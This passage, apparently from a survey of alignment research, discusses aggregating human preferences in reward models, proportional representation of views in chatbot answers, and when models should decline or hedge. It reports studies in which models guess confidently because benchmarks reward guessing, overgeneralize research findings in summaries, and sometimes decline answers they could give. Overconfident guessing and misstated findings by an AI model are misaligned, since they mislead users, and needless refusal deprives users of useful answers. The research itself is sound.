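Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward models can fail too, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width with suitably limited weights. Their polynomial counterexample needs more answers as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They also show that linear models satisfy unanimity under idealized conditions, mainly that the compared answers differ by equal amounts and in evenly spread directions. Even then, the model may not follow a consistent majority ranking.

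Developers could therefore reduce the problem by choosing comparisons carefully, without replacing their training method. It is unclear how much they need to do this, because the proofs use specially constructed cases and don't show how often large reward models contradict a unanimous preference.

### Answering as a randomly chosen person would

A random dictatorship picks one person by lottery and gives the answer that person wants. It gives people no reason to misreport their preferences, and it respects unanimity. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed model can have the same expected impact as such a lottery, so developers don't need a separate model for each person to achieve it.

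Impact here means how much more utility people get from the model than from a random choice between two answers, averaged over all the questions it faces. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, one setting of the model's parameters can match the lottery's average benefit for every person at once, either exactly or as closely as desired. The match holds only on average over questions, so the model may favour a person's view less often than the lottery on one question and more often on another.

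Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary preference training is already close to drawing a random judge for each question and copying that judge's choice. A model trained on everyone's pooled choices has the same average impact as this lottery if the training questions resemble the ones users ask and the model gives answers as often as the fitted scores imply. Suppose A and B are the only candidate answers and judges favor A 60–40. A model that starts out giving them equally often would give A 60 percent of the time when the optimization strength s is 1, but 98 percent of the time when s is 10. Strong optimization can therefore turn something like a lottery into a fixed choice of the majority's answer.

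A lottery also has drawbacks. With all three answers available in the rent example, a random dictatorship would give A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, for an average utility of 0.64. It would never give H, because H is nobody's favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of random dictatorship, measured against a random choice, has no upper limit, because a small group may care intensely about something on which most people have a weak opposite preference.

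That worst case didn't arise in the four datasets tested. But in one of them, with 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, the random dictatorship, standard training and even the model with the highest average utility each left some people worse off than a random choice would have. Setting a minimum benefit for each person solved this but lowered average utility.

### Losses from comparisons and losses from one answer

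If each person in the rent example got their favourite answer, average utility would be 1. Giving everyone H lowers it to 0.9, and giving everyone A lowers it to 0.6. So giving everyone the same answer loses at least 0.1, and training on noise-free comparisons loses another 0.3 because it selects A.

A different voting rule could not reliably recover that 0.3. Suppose instead that the 60 people valued A, H and B at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the 40 valued them at 0, 0.1 and 1. The comparisons would be the same, but A would now be the best answer and H the worst. A rule that chose H in the first case would also have to choose H in the second.

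Developers could collect better information by asking for ratings instead of comparisons, although some people may exaggerate to help their favourite. They could also ask people which answers are acceptable. In the original example, if people accept any answer they value at 0.8 or more, H gets 100 acceptances, A gets 60 and B gets 40.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried the second approach with 20 people in Malaysia. The study used 107 prompts about issues on which cultural, religious or regional background might affect what people accept. Three participants judged each prompt's three answers separately, and could accept as many as they liked. For 79 percent of the prompts, a majority of the judges (at least two of the three) accepted more than one answer, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one answer with majority support. The first answer won on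 57 prompts but had majority support on 79, the second won on 36 but had majority support on 80, and the third won on 14 but had majority support on 73.

The study shows that a single winner can hide how widely people accept the alternatives. Participants accepted 65 percent of all answers. If they had done so at random, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, close to the 79 percent the study found. That figure is therefore weak evidence that the discarded answers reflect distinct cultural outlooks, a claim Chua and colleagues base on participants' written explanations. The study also didn't train a model, and a real reward model would keep a score for each answer, including those that came second.

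Comparisons can reveal how strong a preference is if the same person makes the same one several times. Someone who chooses A over H 61 percent of the time has a weaker preference than someone who does so 98 percent of the time. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove that repeated comparisons from enough people can recover the ranking by average utility. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. One of their methods needs only a constant number of repeats on average, however small the gap.

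Their result strongly suggests that this part of the loss comes from the data, not from the need to combine people's preferences. But the proof assumes that each repeated choice is independent, and people may remember their earlier choices. Current data also contain little repetition. Aiyer and Shao cite an early dataset from the public ranking site LM Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three per user on average.

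*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using the time people take to choose, since a quick decision can indicate a strong preference. This requires no extra questions, but it assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a careful reader with strong views could look indifferent.

Giving everyone the same answer causes a loss that better data would not remove. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, each of which values only its own favourite of two answers. Average utility is 0.5 under any single answer or any lottery between the two, but 1 if each group gets its favourite. Utility distortion doesn't count this loss, because it compares a method only with the best single answer or lottery used for everyone.

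Their own method learns from one comparison per person and adapts its answers to groups that the developer specifies. On people's ratings of four coffees, it reduced the distortion for the worst-off group to 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But coffee is an easy case because nobody needs to know why others prefer a different one. If the rent answer were adapted this way, supporters of a cap would get A, opponents would get B, and neither group would see the other's case. Showing everyone several answers would avoid this but take more space.

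Some losses come from aggregation itself. However much data developers collect, a single score per answer can't represent a cycle in majority preferences. Even if developers knew everyone's exact utilities, they would still have to decide what to maximize. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about the worst-off would choose the first.

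## Representing views in proportion under a length limit

Preference training optimizes for one best answer. A chatbot could instead give a slate, a short list of statements chosen together to represent a population, so that more people find their own view represented. But a short answer has room for only a few statements, so a group that is too small isn't guaranteed to have its view included.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) tried this with views on abortion. They asked 100 US residents to write about whether abortion should be legal, the basis for their opinions and which situations left them unsure. A process built on OpenAI's GPT-4o then reduced the responses to five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

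### How large a group needs to be

If k statements represent n people, each statement's fair share is n/k people, which was 20 in the pilot. Justified representation, a condition from the theory of committee elections, guarantees some representation to like-minded groups of at least this size. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) states the condition for online debates, requiring that whenever at least n/k people have the same opinion, the selection include something that fully represents at least one of them.

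A promise to satisfy the whole group would sometimes be impossible to keep. Suppose four people sit around a table and there is room for two statements, so any two people are enough to claim a place. If each pair of neighbours shares a statement that nobody else likes, four pairs have a claim to only two places.

Suppose again that 60 of 100 people hold view A, 25 hold B and 15 hold C, and that nobody feels represented by a statement of a view they don't hold.

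| Number of statements | Smallest group with a guaranteed place | Views with a guaranteed place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 people | None |
| 2 | 50 | A |
| 3 | 34 | A |
| 4 | 25 | A and B |
| 5 | 20 | A and B |
| 6 | 17 | A and B |
| 7 | 15 | A, B and C |

When an answer contains only one statement, the guarantee applies only if the public is unanimous. These 100 people aren't, so an answer that gave only C would satisfy justified representation, even though it leaves out 85 of them. The condition is therefore almost no help for the very short answers that chatbots often give.

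The guarantee is a minimum, so a slate of three can still include all three views. But then C, with 15 percent of the people, gets as much space as A, with 60 percent. Giving each view its exact share takes 20 statements of equal length: 12 for A, five for B and three for C.

When opinions fall into a few large groups, a few statements can be enough to meet the guarantee. With three groups, a slate of seven needs only one statement for each, which leaves four places for whatever else the developer wants to promote. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) proves a result of this kind for platforms that rank comments by qualities such as civility. In its experiments on comments about campus protests, requiring justified representation made the selection much more representative without lowering other measures of conversational quality.

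Those free places can also make a slate lopsided. One statement for A, one for B and five for C would satisfy justified representation. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) raises this objection and suggests balanced justified representation, a stricter condition that Fish and colleagues introduced. A slate meets this condition if everyone can be assigned to one statement, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), in a way that passes the following test. There must be no group of at least n/k people who would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level.

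In a slate of seven, the balanced condition requires at least four statements for A. Each statement can be matched to at most 15 people, so three statements would leave at least 15 of A's supporters unmatched, which is enough to claim another place. B and C each need at least one statement, so C can have at most two.

With only three statements, however, even the balanced condition allows one statement for A and two for C. The 26 or 27 unmatched supporters of A fall short of the 34 they would need. So the condition comes close to proportional representation only when there are many statements, some of which may repeat each other. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* notes this redundancy as a remaining weakness, though some repetition is hard to avoid if one view gets four of seven statements.

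### Building the slate

Committee elections normally choose from a fixed list of candidates. Fish and colleagues designed a process that instead uses two kinds of query to choose from all the statements a language model might write.

In a discriminative query, the model predicts how a particular person would rate a particular statement. In a generative query, it takes a group of people and a number r, and must produce the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the group, the model has to look for a statement everyone can accept, whereas if r is 1, the statement only has to please one person.

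With 100 people and five places on the slate, the process first searches for a statement and a group of 20 people such that the lowest rating anyone in the group would give the statement is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats this with the other 80, then with 60, and so on.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the slate always satisfies balanced justified representation. To see why, suppose 20 people would all rate some other statement 5 or higher, but each rates their assigned statement below 5. When the process first set aside any of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have picked the other statement and given 20 people a rating of at least 5. The process picks the statement whose least satisfied supporter rates it highest, so everyone it set aside in that round must have rated their statement at least 5. At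 least one of the 20 was set aside in that round, which contradicts the assumption that they all rated their assigned statements below 5.

The guarantee fails if the model can't read enough opinions at once. With 100 people and five statements, no process can ensure even plain justified representation if each generative query covers at most 16 people, however many queries it makes. But the proof relies on artificial cases in which statements with narrow appeal crowd out the popular ones. If opinions have some structure, such as varying along only a few dimensions, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the size of the population. The process could then in principle cover a whole country, with a small chance of failure.

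Real models don't answer perfectly either. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 87 percent of the time. It wrote good statements for groups that already agreed, but it was poor at finding such groups, so Fish and colleagues mostly used a clustering program for that.

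They then showed the five statements to 100 new participants and assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of these participants, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". The average rating was 5.31.

That is an impressive result for five statements, but much of it may be due to GPT-4o rather than the process. When Fish and colleagues simply gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five statements, its statements averaged 5.15, with 78 people in the top two categories. The process did better at protecting groups. The largest group with a shared reason to prefer a statement from the other slate had five people under the process and nine under the simple prompt. Both are well below the 20 needed for a violation, although an untested statement could still have revealed one.

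### Paying by the word

A limit on the number of statements doesn't limit their length. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also called *Generative Social Choice*, set a word limit for the whole slate and count each statement's length against it. A group can claim a statement if the group's share of the people is at least as large as the statement's share of the word limit.

In a 100-word answer, each of the 100 people is in effect entitled to one word. C's supporters can therefore claim a statement of up to 15 words, and three statements of 60, 25 and 15 words give every view its exact share. In a 40-word answer, C gets six words. Under this rule, a small group still gets some words in a shorter answer, but they may be too few to express its view.

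In the follow-up's example, nine people hold view X and one holds the opposite view. Each view has a statement that expresses it perfectly in a tenth of the permitted words. A slate with just these two statements satisfies the unbalanced version of the condition, but Boehmer and colleagues think it could be highly misleading because it gives both views the same space. The balanced version gives X nine tenths of the words.

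If an answer gives X nine tenths of its words because nine in ten people hold it, but one tenth was enough to express X perfectly, the other eight tenths are padding. Stating the proportion instead ("Nine out of ten people hold X") takes only seven words and leaves more room for both sides' reasons. However, readers who skim may remember how much space each view got and forget the number next to it.

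The follow-up also shows how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose the model finds statements with only 80 percent as much support as the best ones, and in effect considers only statements up to 90 percent of the permitted length. (GPT-4o often wrote less than it was allowed to.) A group then has to be 1/(0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.4, times as large to be guaranteed a place. In the 100-word answer, B's 25 supporters would be guaranteed 18 words instead of 25. Errors in predicted ratings weaken the guarantee too. If predictions can be off by one point, everyone in a group may get a statement they rate up to two points below the one they could have claimed, and no process can guarantee a smaller gap.

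Boehmer and colleagues tested a GPT-4o version of their process on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with limits of about 160 words. The slates received average ratings between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 when GPT-4o wrote the whole slate from a single prompt. A version that fixed the number of statements at five and ignored their length produced slates two to three times as long, but these still scored lower.

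These results are weaker evidence than the abortion pilot, because GPT-4o supplied the ratings and none of the people who wrote the reviews or suggestions saw the slates. The process also didn't eliminate violations, since between 5 and 19 percent of the alternative statements the researchers sampled would have given some group a valid complaint.

### Finding out whom a summary leaves out

A chatbot that simply summarizes opinions is not guaranteed to represent them in proportion, and the evidence suggests that it represents minority opinions slightly less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 1,000 Americans' opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about AI's effect on life. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's.

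Every model's summaries represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for AI. Groups picked at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But a program produced the scores, which correlated only moderately with people's judgments. A gap of 0.02 may also make little difference to a reader.

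The paper also used software to find opinions that were unusual for their topic or side, and summaries tended to neglect these as well. Surprisingly, very few of the people who held these opinions also felt part of a minority. One participant made the rare argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but did not feel part of a minority. Another did feel part of one, despite holding the common view that more data was needed before judging tariffs. A developer who fixed the problem for one of these groups could easily miss the other.

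Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026), in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, use voting theory to find out who lost influence in a finished selection, even if nobody knows how it was made. They suppose that each selected item costs one unit of money, shared among the people who approve of it, and work out how much money each person must have had for the selection to make sense. Roughly equal budgets indicate proportional representation, and a person with a small budget is probably underrepresented.

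The paper tests this on 75 comments about Bowling Green, from which a standard summarization program had picked ten. Infrastructure and transit made up 21 percent of the comments but none of the ten, while urban planning and the environment made up 16 percent of the comments and half of the ten. The budgets from the paper's main method reflected this imbalance, averaging 0.12 for transit comments and 0.25 for planning comments. A method based on an older definition gave nearly equal budgets, which did not show the imbalance.

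This test treated each comment as a voter that approved of the comments a language model rated as most similar to it. A comment in favour of a new road might be rated as similar to one against it, and someone who wrote five comments would count five times. The method therefore seems better suited to helping an editor decide what to check than to certifying that a summary is fair.

### Different answers for different users

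Distributional pluralism, which gives different users different views in proportion to their support, doesn't make any answer longer.

In *Representative Language Generation*, Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025) study whether a system can vary its output like this and still produce only valid texts. In their mathematical model, the system receives valid examples one at a time from an unknown "language", which can be any set of texts. After some point, everything it produces must be new and valid. At every step, the probability that it produces something from a given group must also roughly match that group's share of the distinct examples so far. If a third of the animal pictures it has received show cats, a third dogs and a third rabbits, it can't produce only cats.

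Peale and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever the candidate languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if there are infinitely many, and there are finitely many groups that don't overlap. Under a further technical condition, it is also possible with infinitely many overlapping groups, as long as these can be numbered too. Without the technical condition, it can be impossible even with finitely many languages.

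They also prove a negative result about computation. Suppose a system can learn about the languages and groups only by asking finitely many questions at each step, such as whether a text is valid or belongs to a group. No such system can achieve both valid output and proportional variation for every finite collection of languages and groups. Such questions are enough when the output only has to be valid. These theorems show that proportional variation and valid output are compatible in principle, but they provide little evidence about whether any actual chatbot can combine them.

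Experiments suggest that many chatbots can't vary their answers across runs in the proportions they are given. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in one reply, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent. GPT-4o is an old model, but five other model families also picked some numbers far more often than others when asked for a random number from 1 to 100.

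The same thing happened with 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys. When GPT-4o answered as 100 simulated people with different backgrounds, the average error was 0.46, meaning that 46 percent of its answers would have had to change to match the survey. When it estimated the whole distribution in one reply, the error was 0.22. That is still large enough to turn a 60/25/15 split into 82/10/8, so a chatbot should look up a real survey if one exists.

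Training seems to make the problem worse. In one family of models whose developers have published every stage, the error rose from 0.24 before instruction training to 0.44 at the end. Strong optimization during preference training may explain part of this, but it can't explain all of it, because the problem also worsened in a model that, according to public descriptions, had no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

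Different training can reverse much of the damage. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) have a model answer the same question many times and reward answers that are rarer than the target. Each answer's reward is 2 × (q − p), where q is its target share and p is its share of the other answers in the batch. If the target is 60/25/15 for answers A, B and C, and 90 percent of the other answers are A, another A gets 2 × (0.60 − 0.90) = −0.6, while a C that appears nowhere else in the batch gets 2 × (0.15 − 0) = 0.3. Training therefore makes A less common and C more common. Giving the whole batch one score wouldn't work, because the training method subtracts the batch's average from every reward, so every answer would end up with zero and the model would learn nothing.

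The method removed 80 to 92 percent of the avoidable error on new prompts that stated either the colours of balls in an urn or the results of opinion surveys. It removed 61 to 72 percent on a task about book preferences that the model had not been trained on. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about two percentage points. Arabi and colleagues used a small model that chose from at most six listed options, so it is not yet known whether the method works for a chatbot that writes its own paragraphs.

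Even perfect variation would show each user only one view per answer. Someone who asked five times would have a 44 percent chance of never seeing C. A single answer that states the shares avoids this and, for current models, is probably more accurate too. Variation makes more sense when researchers use a model to simulate a population, or when the aim is to stop millions of identical answers from pushing everyone towards the same view.

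### Whose proportions?

All these methods require choosing a population, and that choice can change the answer more than the choice of method does. Suppose the question is whether a rent cap will lower average rents (A), leave them unchanged (B) or raise them (C). The table gives invented shares for each view in three possible populations.

| Whose views count | A | B | C | Guaranteed a place in four statements | Largest share |
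|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 60 percent | 25 percent | 15 percent | A and B | A |
| Economists | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent | B and C | C |
| News articles | 55 percent | 10 percent | 35 percent | A and C | A |

The rule is the same in each row, but it guarantees places for a different pair of views. A chatbot could represent any of these populations faithfully and still give an answer that looks slanted to someone who had a different population in mind.

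For a factual question like this, the economists' views are probably the best evidence of the three, although their 50 percent for C is not the probability that C is true. If the question is whether a cap would be fair, economists have no special authority, and the views of the people who would live with the policy should count for more. Article counts measure what gets published. Wikipedia's due weight rule has a similar basis, prominence in reliable sources, but a few prolific writers can dominate a simple count.

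If nobody chooses a population, the training data may determine it. Peale and colleagues define representation by shares of the distinct training examples, so a group that writes more gets more weight. They suggest that developers could supply a "gold-standard" set of examples with the right balance of views, but somebody would still have to decide what that balance is.

A survey avoids some of these problems but also depends on assumptions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that ordinary polls treat a random sample as a small copy of the public and record opinions that people may have barely considered. Deliberative polls let participants hear arguments first, to estimate what the public would think if it were better informed. On the rent question, the two kinds of poll could give different shares for each view in the same city.

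Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. In their view, a summary can be a reasonable representation that helps people understand one another, but it shouldn't be used to make binding decisions. Some choices of population are still better than others. Revel and Pénigaud also say that a reasonable representation must respond to real changes in people's preferences, and a survey of a representative sample does this better than a count of the comments that happen to be online.

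Naming the population is a safeguard that takes few words. "60 percent of residents, but 20 percent of economists, expect rents to fall" covers two populations in 13 words, but it leaves no room for B or C.

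## When to decline, hedge or give less detail

A chatbot that can give only one view also has to decide whether it is sure enough to state it. It can instead decline, hedge with a word such as "probably", or make a vaguer claim that is more likely to be true. Each of these tells the user less than a direct answer would, so the choice depends partly on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

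Most tests of AI models don't account for that difference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found that nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know", so it scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with even a 1 percent chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. The tenth test, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance, but possibly less than for a fair answer with some invented facts.

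Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, which pushes models towards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and so made far fewer errors.

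### Setting a price for errors

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer. The tester picks a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table applies this rule to a model that is 60 percent sure of its answer.

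| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 | Decline |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.

Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on the stakes. A chatbot that invents the meaning of an acronym does less harm than one that invents the weight limit of a lift.

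In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and told them how the test would score errors and refusals. The models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 percent of a model's answers were right. These four models were far too confident, though newer ones may do better.

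The same experiment shows how scoring can discourage developers from using a remedy that works. The researchers had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. When the question didn't include the scoring rule, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question included the rule, a version of the same remedy raised the score at every penalty.

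Stating the stakes can also be useful outside of tests. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4, so answering was worthwhile only above 70 percent confidence. They also asked for a confidence score and added principles about honesty and evidence. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini then answered 56 percent of the time. It held back 64 percent of the answers that would have been wrong and 19 percent of those that would have been right.

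When told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29 percent of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2 percent. The word "uncertain" doesn't specify a confidence threshold, and the two models' thresholds were evidently very high. But GPT-5 mini was still overconfident when the prompt stated the payoffs. About 36 percent of the answers it gave were wrong, while the payoffs justified an error rate of at most 30 percent.

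So how well the rule works depends on how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Claude-4-Sonnet was right 68.5 percent of the time when it expressed 95 percent confidence. At a threshold of 0.75, it would answer those questions and lose an average of 0.26 points on each. Poor pooling causes the opposite mistake. For example, a chatbot that averages two experts' forecasts can end up underconfident and decline a question it should have answered.

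### Giving a vaguer answer

When a model declines to answer, it also withholds any less specific answer it could have given reliably. For example, a model that can't give the date of someone's birthday may still assign a high probability to its being in autumn. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a way to make an answer less specific until it is reliable enough.

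Their method has a model answer the same question 100 times. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "New York" and "NYC". It takes the most common answer and adds similar ones to form larger and larger sets. For each set, it writes a claim meant to be true of every answer in the set and false of the others. Suppose the question is which US city is the largest, and the most common answer is Los Angeles. If the next set adds New York but not Chicago, the claim could be "a coastal city", which is correct even though Los Angeles is not.

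The researchers then use questions with known answers to work out how many of the 100 answers a set has to cover for its claims to reach a chosen accuracy. This gives a statistical guarantee of accuracy across many new questions of the same kind, but any single answer can still be wrong.

The method worked as intended on SimpleQA and on a set of real Google searches. On SimpleQA, a small Llama model became more accurate than GPT-4o by answering less specifically. It also did much better than a version of itself that declined when unsure. When asked where Pepi Litman was born, the model first said Kiev, which was wrong. A less specific answer, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was still wrong, but dropping "central or eastern" made it correct.

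Some of this success comes from the scoring, which counted any relevant claim consistent with the true answer as correct, however vague. Jiang and colleagues measured informativeness separately and found that it fell steadily as accuracy rose. Whether "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine" is more useful than "I don't know" depends on why the user asked.

Vaguer answers to contested questions soon become uninformative, because the plausible answers often point in opposite directions. Suppose the evidence gives a 60 percent chance that a rent cap will lower average rents, a 25 percent chance that it will leave them unchanged and a 15 percent chance that it will raise them. If a chatbot should assert only claims with a probability of at least 0.75, it shouldn't say that rents will fall, but it can say that they won't rise, which is 85 percent likely. If the threshold is 0.9, it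 can say only that rents will fall, rise or stay the same.

"Rents won't rise" also leaves out the people who expect a rise, so a vaguer answer can reduce coverage. A hedge such as "There is a 60 percent chance that rents will fall" keeps more information and doesn't rule anything out. Jiang and colleagues object that people interpret words like "possibly" differently and that hedged claims are hard for other programs to use. Stating the probability as a number largely avoids the first problem. For a person reading about rents, the numerical hedge seems better than "Rents won't rise".

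### Shorter answers and stronger claims

Leaving out a detail makes a claim safer only if the remaining claim asserts less. For example, a hypothetical study might find that a rent cap lowered rents by 5 percent in one city. Leaving out "by 5 percent" makes the claim weaker and more likely to be true. But dropping "in one city" and switching to the present tense turns it into "rent caps lower rents by 5 percent", which is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

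AI models often make this second kind of cut when they summarize research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when asked to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

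The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalization compared with summaries written by people. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 20 percent of the human summaries contained one, the same odds ratio would mean that about 55 percent of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times as many.

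People who summarize research also have to shorten it, so a length limit can't be the whole explanation. Some of the caution adds no words, since "the drug helped patients" is just as long as "the drug helps patients". Naming the group the researchers studied does take a few more words.

Newer models have replaced those in the study, and their rates may be different. *Generics in science communication* (2026) didn't repeat the summary test, but it suggests one reason the problem could persist. Language models rated scientific generics, which are claims such as "the drug helps patients" that don't specify how many patients or which ones, higher than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human participants clearly disfavoured them. If models find such claims more credible than people do, they may be less likely to keep the qualifications.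 The paper notes that a generic can be appropriate when the evidence is strong, although it may still hide differences between individuals.

Overgeneralizing can make disagreement on a contested question look larger than it is. For example, one study may find that rent caps lowered rents in one city, and another that they raised rents in a different city. Shortening this to "some studies show that rent caps lower rents, while others show that they raise them" suggests that the researchers contradict each other, when both findings could be right.

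### Missing, vague and conflicting evidence

A chatbot may also have to answer from documents that don't settle the question. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) tested this with the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They asked Qwen3.6 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 where a party stood on an issue and supplied a passage about its position. In some versions they removed the passage, made it vague, or added a conflicting one based on another party's position.

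Three smaller models scored each answer on whether it represented the passage accurately, avoided taking sides and expressed the right amount of certainty. The table covers the German election and lists the average of these scores as adherence.

| Evidence supplied | Adherence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 97 percent | Softening a party's strong language |
| Missing | 86 percent | Answering from memory |
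| Vague | 85 percent | Reading a definite position into the passage |
| Contradictory | 80 percent | Following one passage, or covering neither fully |

The types of evidence and the models ranked in the same order in Dutch as in German, but the Dutch scores were higher. Adding irrelevant passages, or replacing the party's position with an opponent's, lowered the German scores by no more than a point. The models usually avoided taking sides whatever the evidence, so the overall averages understate how badly they handled conflicting passages. If impartiality stayed near its overall level of 98 percent, the other two scores averaged only about 71 percent when the passages conflicted.

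When passages in the German data contradicted each other, GPT and Qwen often followed whichever came first, though this pattern didn't appear in the Dutch data. A better answer would be "One source says the party supports the policy, and another says it opposes it," which is short and neutral and doesn't claim more certainty than the evidence allows.

The models' answers from memory are harder to judge. When the passage was missing, GPT always declined. Claude and Qwen almost always said that the evidence was missing but often answered anyway. Of these answers from memory, 93 percent of Claude's and 79 percent of Qwen's matched the party's real position. Peters and colleagues count them as failures. Under the scoring rule for errors, however, Claude's answers would average 0.3 points even at a threshold of 0.9. Qwen's would average 0.16 points at a threshold of 0.75 and -1.1 at 0.9.

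Peters and colleagues reply that parties change their positions after a model's training ends, and these models probably did well because their training ended close to the elections. That is a good reason to give the date of the information, but a weak reason to withhold it from a user who has no other source. A chatbot could say that it has no document on the issue but that the party supported the policy in early 2025.

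The exact scores deserve some caution because no human checked the judging models' verdicts and the contradictions were artificial. The scoring also counts a minor unsupported detail as being as serious as an invented central argument.

### Correct, unbiased and decisive

Venugopal's conjecture implies that even better models would have to decline or hedge on questions like the scholarship one, because no reply can be correct (it follows from the available information), unbiased (it favors no answer without grounds) and decisive (it names one answer) at once.

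Naming either student is both incorrect in this sense and biased, and neither failure depends on the other. So decisiveness conflicts separately with being correct and with being unbiased, almost by definition. A chatbot can be both correct and unbiased by asking what the scholarship is for.

In a true trilemma, any two of the three demands can hold together. Venugopal suggests that a reply can be correct and decisive if some bias is allowed, for example by choosing the student with the higher grades. But that answer follows only if merit is the criterion, which isn't stated in the question. By Venugopal's own formal argument, a reply that relies on an unstated criterion is incorrect as well as biased.

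The definition of correctness is also so strict that hardly any prediction about a policy would count as correct, because trial results and price data never logically imply a forecast. In effect, the definition sets the confidence threshold at 100 percent, where the penalty for an error becomes infinite. With a threshold of 75 percent, many contested questions of fact can have a decisive answer.

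Conditional answers avoid the conflict, as Venugopal accepts. A chatbot asked which of three Indian cities is best to live in can suggest Bengaluru for a career in technology, Mumbai for finance or media, and Delhi for government. If a user asks which of two students is more deserving and insists on one name, the chatbot can answer with a stated assumption, such as "If need matters most, the second student." This picks a student and shows the user what would change the answer. Calling them equally deserving wouldn't avoid the problem, because the question doesn't support that claim either.

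### An auction inside the model

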